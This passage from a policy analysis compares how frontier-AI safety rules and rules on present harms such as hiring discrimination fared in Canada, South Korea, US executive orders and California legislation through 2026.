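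The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). No successor to AIDA has been found so far. Canada therefore has none of the duties for high-impact or general-purpose systems that the minister proposed in 2023.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly approved its law after the ruling and opposition parties agreed on it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Besides the two kinds of rule, the law also includes support for the AI industry, which the Canadian bill lacked. Its full title reflects this by naming the development of AI before trust in it. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

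Its present-harm rules cover "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the duties of companies that offer such systems:

- give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data
- draw up and carry out a plan to protect users
- make human intervention and supervision possible
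- document the measures taken for safety and trust

These companies must also make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it into a product, which is a weaker duty than having to carry out the assessment.

The frontier rules apply to "high-performance" AI. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same as in American laws. Article 32 of the Act requires developers of these systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The high-impact duties are in Articles 33 to 35. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both sets of rules. Separate transparency rules cover generative AI.

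The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Park (2026). Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that the government had announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines. Unlike the EU's postponement, the grace period covers both kinds of rule. The duties that protect Korean job applicants and those that apply to frontier developers both exist, but for now the government has promised not to fine anyone for ignoring them.

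### Objections in South Korea

In South Korea, companies mostly complained that they could not tell what the law required. Comments on the draft decree centred on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI, and some asked the government to suspend the duties altogether. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reports that the science ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that companies were still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect.

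Other critics considered the law too weak. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, the ministry used the decree to narrow the law's reach and delay its consequences, and official documents described the intended effect as equivalent to a regulatory moratorium. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, made both kinds of complaint at a conference in Seoul in November 2026. Kang said that the law left unclear who owed which duties, and that people harmed when an AI system acts on its own lacked adequate means of redress, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

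Members of the National Assembly have responded with proposals for both kinds of rule. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious danger to national security or public safety. Another, from the left-wing Progressive Party, would extend the high-impact category, which already covers hiring, to software that assigns work and manages staff. Other bills would loosen the labelling duties for AI-generated content or add children to the groups entitled to special protection.

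In September Cha Ji-ho of the ruling Democratic Party and colleagues proposed a separate law on citizens' rights. It would let people demand an explanation or review of an AI decision and guarantee equal access to public AI services. 김 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*, described the proposal as an attempt to fill gaps in an Act built around industry, technology and safety. That comes close to claiming that safety rules crowded out rules on present harms, but the sponsors also named industrial policy, and the existing Act already addresses present harms in hiring and lending.

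The separate bill may face an obstacle because the government's National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Supporters of stronger rights may therefore have to pursue them through the Basic Act, alongside members who want stricter rules for the most capable models.

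### When does bundling help?

Bundling rules in one bill ties the fate of each part to that of the others. Whether this helps a present-harm rule depends on how much opposition the other parts attract and on who controls the legislature. The Canadian government lacked a majority, and the opposition could outvote it six to five in committee, so any contested part could hold up the rest. In South Korea, the main parties had already agreed, and the Act offered something to both industry and people worried about AI.

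The Korean rules also carried low penalties. A fine of $20,000 is a small risk for a large company, which may have reduced resistance and helped both kinds of rule pass. But low penalties limit what either kind can achieve. The parties might also have agreed to the high-impact duties without the rest of the Act.

Neither country has a documented case of legislators giving up a protection for individuals to win a frontier rule. In Canada the same letter strengthened both kinds of rule, and in South Korea both passed together and now await enforcement. Combining them did create a different problem in Canada, because a privacy reform with broad support stayed tied to AIDA, an AI act that most of its critics wanted to rewrite. If Bill C-36, a privacy bill without the AI act, also stalls over who should enforce it, AIDA will look less responsible for the failure of 2025.

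## What did Executive Order 14110 do for each kind of rule, and what survived its revocation?

President Biden combined the two kinds of rule without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, instructed more than 50 federal bodies to work on dangerous models, discrimination and much else. President Trump could also revoke it without a vote, and did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Since then the federal government has continued voluntary testing of frontier models but has withdrawn much of its guidance on discrimination by AI, mainly because the administration opposes anti-discrimination policy in general.

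### What the order contained

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where a statute already gives the government that power. The order divided most of its work by subject:

- **Safety and security (section 4):** reports from developers of the largest models, testing guidelines, and work on biological and cyber risks
- **Innovation and competition (section 5):** research funding, visas for AI specialists, help for small firms
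- **Workers (section 6):** principles for employers that use AI to manage staff
- **Civil rights (section 7):** guidance on AI in hiring, housing and public benefits, and a report on its use in criminal justice
- **Consumers, patients, passengers and students (section 8):** plans for safe use of AI in health care, transport and schools
- **Privacy (section 9):** a review of the personal data that agencies buy, and guidelines on privacy-protecting techniques
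- **Government use (section 10):** rules for agencies' own AI, and a hiring drive
- **International work (section 11):** cooperation with other governments on standards and risks

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners broke the order down into 150 requirements. HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) places about two-thirds of these in the sections on safety, innovation and government use, which leaves about 50 for everything else, including workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Counted by subject, 23 requirements dealt with safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 21 dealt with recruiting AI specialists into government. The counts are a poor guide to importance, because one requirement might be a single meeting and another a policy for every agency.

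Deadlines differed more clearly. The order set a fixed date for 90% of the safety requirements, 64% of those on civil rights, half of those on workers, and half of those on privacy. In earlier research on AI orders, the Stanford team had found that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, so safety work started with an advantage.

### Which duties were binding?

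The order's safety section contained its main duty on AI companies. Any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model" had to report to the Commerce Department on its training runs, its protections against model theft, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's text, defined the term to cover models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

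Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied above the 10^26 threshold, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Companies did not need permission to release a model.

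In January 2024 Commerce began collecting the information through a survey, without disclosing which companies had to answer. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Commerce had also proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their machines.

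The civil rights section mostly produced guidance, which explains how existing law applies and creates no new duties. For instance, the Labor Department told federal contractors that their equal opportunity obligations still applied when software screened job applicants. A rejected applicant could sue only under the underlying statute, not for a breach of the guidance. The order's consumer protection provisions were weaker still. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), so the order could only encourage them to act.

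The strongest present-harm rule applied to the government. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, look for discrimination and reduce it, and tell people when the AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. The order therefore led to one binding frontier duty for companies, one set of binding present-harm duties for agencies, and nonbinding advice for private employers and landlords.

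The AI Safety Institute had no power to compel anyone. The Commerce Department announced it two days after the order, as part of the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute was to develop standards and tests for AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine new models before and after release.

### Did frontier work slow civil rights work?

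The White House reported that agencies had completed every requirement due in the first 90 days. Stanford HAI could verify that 19 of the 21 it listed were finished or had made substantive progress. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counts 11 of 21 requirements as fully verified at 90 days and 49 of 69 at 180 days. These counts rely on public evidence, so a task that an agency finished without publishing anything is counted as unverified. They cover the whole order and are not broken down by section.

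The dates of individual tasks give a better comparison:

| Task | Kind of rule | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Frontier | 28 January 2024 | Survey under way in January 2024; permanent rule still a proposal in January 2025 |
| NIST guidance on generative AI risks | Both | 26 July 2024 | Published on the due date |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Present harm | 28 March 2024 | Published on the due date |
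| Principles for employers | Present harm | 27 April 2024 | Published on 16 May 2024 |
| Guidance for contractors on AI in hiring | Present harm | 29 October 2024 | Published six months early |
| Report on AI in criminal justice | Present harm | 29 October 2024 | Published on 3 December 2024 |

Some present-harm tasks were a few weeks late, but the frontier reporting rule was further from completion than any of them, partly because a binding rule, unlike guidance, needs public notice and comment. The two kinds of work also drew on different staff, with Commerce leading much of the frontier work and the Labor, Housing and Justice Departments leading much of the civil rights work. The White House budget office was a possible bottleneck because it was responsible for 12 requirements, but it issued its most important present-harm rule on time. There is no sign here that frontier work delayed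 protection against discrimination.

### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a single line of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in CounselStack's copy of the US Code. Executive Order 14148 also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which the AI order had cited as a foundation for its civil rights work. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order, saying it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

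Revoking the order did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under it. Three days later, a second order directed senior officials to review all of those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Some technical work continued. In March 2025, for example, NIST published its final guidelines on differential privacy, a method of drawing statistics from a dataset without exposing the people in it.

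The reporting duty did not survive the revocation in the same way. It depended on the President's instruction to Commerce, and no final version of the proposed rule has been found so far.

### Withdrawn guidance and disparate impact

On 27 January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, removed its AI guidance from its website. One document explained how hiring software could screen out disabled applicants. Another explained how employers could check whether a tool rejected some groups more often than others, and warned that employers might be responsible for a tool another company had built. The EEOC had published these in 2022 and 2023, before Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

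The Labor Department's hiring guidance for contractors was also taken down. It lost its legal basis on 21 January, when Trump revoked a 1965 order requiring federal contractors to take affirmative action. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. One was a 2024 circular telling employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply when they bought algorithmic scores of workers from outside companies.

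The most far-reaching change came in April 2025, when Trump signed an order, whose title does not mention AI, telling agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine matters particularly for AI because a program that ranks CVs has no intentions that a court could examine, so the best evidence of discrimination is usually that it ranks women or Black applicants lower.

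That September the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot amend a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue an employer over a biased hiring tool, though probably without the EEOC, which used to investigate such complaints. Proving a pattern usually takes data on many applicants.

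### Agencies' own use of AI, and the "woke AI" order

The rules for agencies' own use of AI survived in a weaker form. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. They have also kept the chief AI officers that M-24-10 required. But the new memo dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and the duty to notify people after an adverse decision. Agencies must still consider civil rights, but only as one part of their assessment of the AI's effects.

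These rules survived partly because they did not depend on Biden's order alone. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, required the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The new administration could rewrite that guidance but still had to have some.

In July 2025 Trump added a rule about bias in the models themselves. His order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that distorts a model's answers. Agencies enforce the order through contracts, so it binds companies that want federal business.

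A tool that ranks older applicants lower would not break this rule, because the order concerns the political slant of a model's answers. The order may even discourage developers from correcting such patterns if they fear officials will see the correction as ideological. There is no good evidence yet of how many developers have reacted this way.

### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the body kept most of its work. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk. FedScoop judged that the body's main role was more or less the same, since it would continue to evaluate models' capabilities and vulnerabilities. SSTI reported that the new remit made CAISI the industry's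 main contact in the government for testing.

The centre changed its name again after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department explained. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", but does not mention discrimination.

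The centre remains but has not been stable. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The administration first picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in July that Fall had resigned after about three months. In an August letter to Commerce, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both men, and complained that the centre had no permanent director. By November, the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

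### The June 2026 order

The White House returned to frontier-model policy because models became much better at hacking. Mondaq identifies the catalyst as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration cancelled an earlier version of its new executive order at the last minute, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation.

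Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
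3. The developer and the government choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Biden's 2023 reporting duty applied above a public compute threshold and covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. The 2026 framework uses only a secret measure of hacking ability to decide which models to review. It goes further in one respect, because participating developers hand over the model itself, while Biden's order required only information about it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the 2026 order as the first of Trump's AI orders to give the government a role in assessing models' security capabilities. CAISI had already been doing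 similar tests under voluntary agreements dating from the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The framework's effectiveness is hard to judge because the government has kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The administration later refused to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept claims about advanced AI without verifiable evidence.

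On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is also voluntary. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

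The government has used compulsion at least once. According to Mitchell, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models before Fall's resignation in July because of their hacking ability, and lifted them after about two weeks. Commerce could do this under export law, without any frontier statute. Knowing this may make it harder for a company to refuse a "voluntary" review.

### Where each provision stands

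| Provision | January 2025, before the revocation | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | Binding on developers; permanent rule proposed | No federal duty |
| Testing by the Safety Institute | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, under the name CAISSI |
| Government access before release | Through those agreements | Also through a voluntary, unpublished framework for models with advanced hacking ability |
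| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | Binding, with a duty to reduce discrimination | Binding, without that separate duty |
| EEOC guidance on hiring software | In place since 2022–23 | Removed; the statutes still apply |
| Labor Department guidance for contractors | In place | Removed |
| CFPB circular on algorithmic scores of workers | In place | Withdrawn |
| Federal enforcement based on disparate impact | Available | Largely abandoned; private lawsuits remain |
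| Political neutrality of models the government buys | No such rule | Binding through contracts |

### Why the two strands diverged

The timing rules out the simplest version of crowding out. Agencies removed the guidance on discrimination between January and May 2025, more than a year before the June 2026 order. The only binding frontier duty on companies also ended in those months. Nothing in the public record suggests that the administration gave up civil rights guidance to get frontier rules, which it did not want either.

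The measures outside Biden's AI order are the closest we have to a comparison group. The EEOC's guidance predated the order, the racial equity orders were separate from it, and the doctrine of disparate impact is decades older than either. All of them met the same opposition as the order's civil rights section. The Trump administration would very probably have withdrawn the AI guidance even if Biden had never asked developers to report on large models. After a December 2025 order against state AI laws, the Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury.

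Putting both kinds of rule in one order may have hurt one of them, but it is unclear which. The Republican platform attacked the order as a whole, so the order's language on equity could have helped bring down the reporting duty. But companies, lobbyists and members of Congress also resisted the duty itself, according to Stanford HAI's tracker. A separate order on frontier safety might have lasted longer, though a mandatory version probably would not have, since the administration still refuses to license models.

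Frontier testing recovered because the new administration accepted the justification for it. Hacking by AI threatens military networks, banks and hospitals, and the security agencies that would have to respond had a direct interest in seeing the models early. Protection from discrimination had no comparable support in the administration. It held up best where Congress had already legislated. The budget office still has to issue guidance on agencies' AI, and employers can still face private lawsuits over biased hiring tools.

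## Did California's frontier bills cost it a law on automated decisions?

California is the closest test of whether frontier bills compete with bills on automated decisions, because its legislature handled the two separately but in the same sessions. It enacted a frontier law in 2025 but still has no general law on automated decisions, although one member has been proposing one since 2023. The frontier bills probably did not cause that failure, because the bills on automated decisions had different authors and backers, and businesses in many industries opposed them. In 2026, with the frontier law in force, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law on automated firing and discipline.

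### The two bills of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. According to Global Relay's *Newsom vetoes historic California AI safety bill*, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop and used more than 10^26 operations in training. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used 3 × 10^25 operations.

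The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety before release and sought to make them liable for severe harm, The Hill reported. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that supplied computing power would have had duties too, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work.

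AB 2930, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was a present-harm bill. It covered tools that make, or are a controlling factor in, consequential decisions such as those about jobs and housing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). It would have barred deployers from using a tool in a way that led to unlawful discrimination. Developers and deployers would have had to do impact assessments, and people would have had the right to know about the tool, opt out of it and have its use explained, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024). A retailer that ranked CVs with software would have had to tell applicants in advance.

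| | SB 1047 | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Scott Wiener | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |
| Who would have had duties | Developers of the largest models, and suppliers of computing power | Developers and deployers of decision tools, including government agencies |
| Main duties | Safety tests, safeguards, ability to shut a model down | Impact assessments, notice, opt-out, explanation |
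| Outside backers | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | No outside sponsor |
| Outcome in 2024 | Passed, then vetoed on 29 September | Shelved on 31 August without a final vote |

### How AB 2930 failed

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on 15 February 2024. Its first hearing was easy because it was before the Assembly's privacy committee, which she chaired. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) lists seven rounds of amendments between 22 April and 15 August, four of them in the Senate. The bill originally also covered housing, finance and legal services, but by the end of August it covered only employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). It went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned for the year.

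SB 1047 is unlikely to have taken the agenda time that AB 2930 needed, even though AB 2930 died in the last 15 minutes of the session. A California bill starts in its author's house and then goes to the other one, so in August SB 1047 needed votes mainly in the Assembly, while AB 2930 needed them in the Senate. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the bill then had to return to the Senate only for agreement on its amendments.

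The legislature can also pass many AI bills at once. Three other AI bills went to the governor that August, according to Fisher Phillips' *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two years later, legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the final day of the session alone. The repeated amendments and the narrowing of the bill to employment suggest that Bauer-Kahan lacked votes, though she may also have lacked time.

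The order of events also counts against displacement. According to CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news site, Bauer-Kahan had been trying to pass a law on automated decisions for three years by September 2025. Her first attempt therefore failed in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### Did anyone have to choose?

Work on frontier bills could have taken effort away from AB 2930 only if the same people wanted to work on both. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by three groups, is the clearest record of who supported SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrates on catastrophic risk. Encode Justice is a youth group that began with a campaign against an algorithm for deciding who stays in jail before trial, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on incomes and corporate power. So at least two of the three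 came from outside the movement worried about extinction and might have been willing to support AB 2930.

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes the bill and lobbies for it. AB 2930 had no such group, and the Assembly committee described it as author-sponsored. SB 1047 therefore could not have taken staff from its sponsor. Groups that might have sponsored AB 2930 may still have been busy with SB 1047, and Encode Justice is the most plausible candidate.

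Evidence from 2025 makes this less likely. Bauer-Kahan tried again that year with AB 1018, which had two sponsors, the service workers' union SEIU California and TechEquity Action, a group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *Automated decision systems*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan thus had more organised support in 2025, when Wiener's second frontier bill succeeded, than in 2024, when his first one failed.

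Bauer-Kahan and Wiener do not seem to have been rivals either. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025, when it passed 11–2.

This test does not establish whether the unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations that cared about biased software supported, opposed or ignored SB 1047. Committee lists of its supporters and lobbying disclosures for both bills would show where each group put its money and staff. Without that comparison, we can say only that no group is known to have given up AB 2930 to work on SB 1047.

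The technology industry did oppose both bills. It campaigned intensely against SB 1047, according to Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024), and its concerns helped stop AB 1018 a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

### The argument in the veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, four weeks after AB 2930 failed. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. He argued that because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for setting strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

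The complaint about small models supports a wider frontier rule that measures danger by something better than size, while the complaint about basic functions supports a rule about uses. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 ignored whether a system is used in high-risk settings or "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". These criteria are close to those of AB 2930, whose duties depended entirely on whether a tool was used in making an important decision about someone. Newsom therefore used the reasoning behind present-harm rules to reject a frontier rule, just after the legislature failed to send him a broad present-harm rule.

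The reasoning is weak as a criticism of a law meant to prevent catastrophe. A model that could help someone build a weapon has that capability whether a company sells it as a recipe assistant or a chemistry tool. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a state cannot enforce limits on how people use dangerous systems if it lets developers build them unsafely. The reasoning works much better for discrimination, where the harm does depend on the use. A language model doesn't harm a job applicant until an employer uses it to screen applications.

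Newsom did not reject frontier rules as such. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing. He wanted the rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state.

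He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days to deal with "specific, known risks". They included:

- three bills to reduce the harm from election-related content, which JURIST called landmark laws
- two bills that protect performers from AI copies of their likeness, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*
- SB 1120, which leaves the decision on whether treatment is medically necessary to a licensed clinician when a health insurer uses AI

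SB 1120 regulates automated decisions, but only in one industry. The other laws address deception and the misuse of a person's image. None of them would have helped someone rejected by a hiring tool or a tenant-screening program.

Vetoing a frontier bill may have made it easier for Newsom to present himself as a supporter of narrow bills, and so made him more willing to sign them. But nothing in his message indicates that he would otherwise have refused them. His later decisions are better evidence of how much he believed the argument about uses.

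### SB 53 and SB 7

The Joint California AI Policy Working Group, which Newsom had convened, published its report in 2025. He signed SB 53 that September, and in the signing statement (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked him for convening the group and working with the legislature to refine the bill. SB 53 kept a compute threshold, which Newsom had criticised a year earlier, but it relies on disclosure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025), it replaced SB 1047's liability and shutdown duties with published safety plans, incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and whistleblower protections.

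That autumn Newsom also vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which regulated a use of AI. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, it would have required employers that used AI for consequential employment decisions to give written notice and to have a human review any decision to discipline or dismiss someone. This was the "critical decision-making" that SB 1047 had supposedly neglected. If Newsom had been committed to regulating uses instead of models, one would expect him to sign SB 7 and reject SB 53. He did the opposite, which suggests that the burden on business mattered more to him than the kind of rule. SB 53 required disclosures from a few very large developers and put no burden on employers in general, whereas SB 7 would have applied to most employers.

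The strongest evidence for crowding out in California is that the same governor signed SB 53, a frontier rule, and rejected SB 7, a present-harm rule, within weeks. Signing SB 53 could have given him political cover, because he could claim to lead on AI while refusing the bill that more companies disliked. But he also signed several narrower consumer bills in October 2025, which the Consumer Federation of America's *California Enacts Suite of Innovative Tech Regulations* (2025) welcomed as concrete protection against manipulative AI. The cover from SB 53 would also have been just as useful in 2026, when he signed a successor to SB 7.

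### AB 1018 and the Senate

AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's broadest attempt, would have required businesses and government agencies to tell people when automated systems made important decisions about them, such as on apartment leases, school admissions, hiring and promotion. Developers would have had to check their products for bias, and people could have corrected and appealed decisions.

In June 2025 the Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The bill then passed two Senate committees, but on 12 September, the day before adjournment, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026. CalMatters reported that she wanted more time to talk to Newsom and to more than 70 opponents. *1018 Legislative Update* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) includes a statement of support that blames "massive industry opposition" for the delay.

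Senator Wiener, who wrote both frontier bills, was most likely carrying out Bauer-Kahan's decision when he had AB 1018 moved to the inactive file. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, a log of the bill's progress, records the move as made "at the request of Senator Wiener", which could look suspicious given his frontier bills. But an Assembly member cannot make motions in the Senate, so a senator has to handle her bill there. Bauer-Kahan had already announced the delay, and Wiener had voted for the bill two months earlier.

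She revived the bill on 21 August 2026 with large cuts. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by the Orange County Business Council (OCBC), an opponent of the bill, lists the main ones:

- Several duties on employers now applied only if the decision went against the person.
- Developers no longer had to carry out impact assessments or pay for third-party audits, and mainly had to give employers instructions and technical information.
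- Several uses in education disappeared from the bill.
- Companies had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.

The amendments removed much of the bill's protections against bias. OCBC acknowledged that the changes were meaningful but still opposed the bill, objecting to the remaining risk of lawsuits and to another layer of rules on top of existing privacy and employment law.

AB 1018 was ready for a Senate vote on 30 August, and the session ended the next day. Two bill trackers, FastDemocracy and CalMatters' *AB 1018*, record no later vote, so the bill appears to have died. The frontier bills don't explain the result. Businesses objected to AB 1018 in 2025, when it included audits, and again in 2026, when it no longer did.

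### The workplace law of 2026

Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on 30 September. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer must tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision and, on request, describe the data it used. The law also forbids employers to use these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

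SB 947 covers less than SB 7 did. SB 7 required notice for consequential employment decisions in general, while SB 947 requires it only after discipline or dismissal, and only when the system was the main basis for the decision.

Organised labour was decisive, at least by its own account. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition, arguing that overly broad definitions would make compliance difficult. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026), of the digital rights group EFF, credited labour groups with the victory. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes TechEquity's Samantha Gordon, who said that workers had overcome a corporate campaign costing millions of dollars. Merchant openly sympathises with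 the unions, and notes that legislators scaled down some of the bills to get them passed.

Newsom signed related bills that restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to infer workers' emotions. But he vetoed a bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, and another that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before adopting AI that affects their members.

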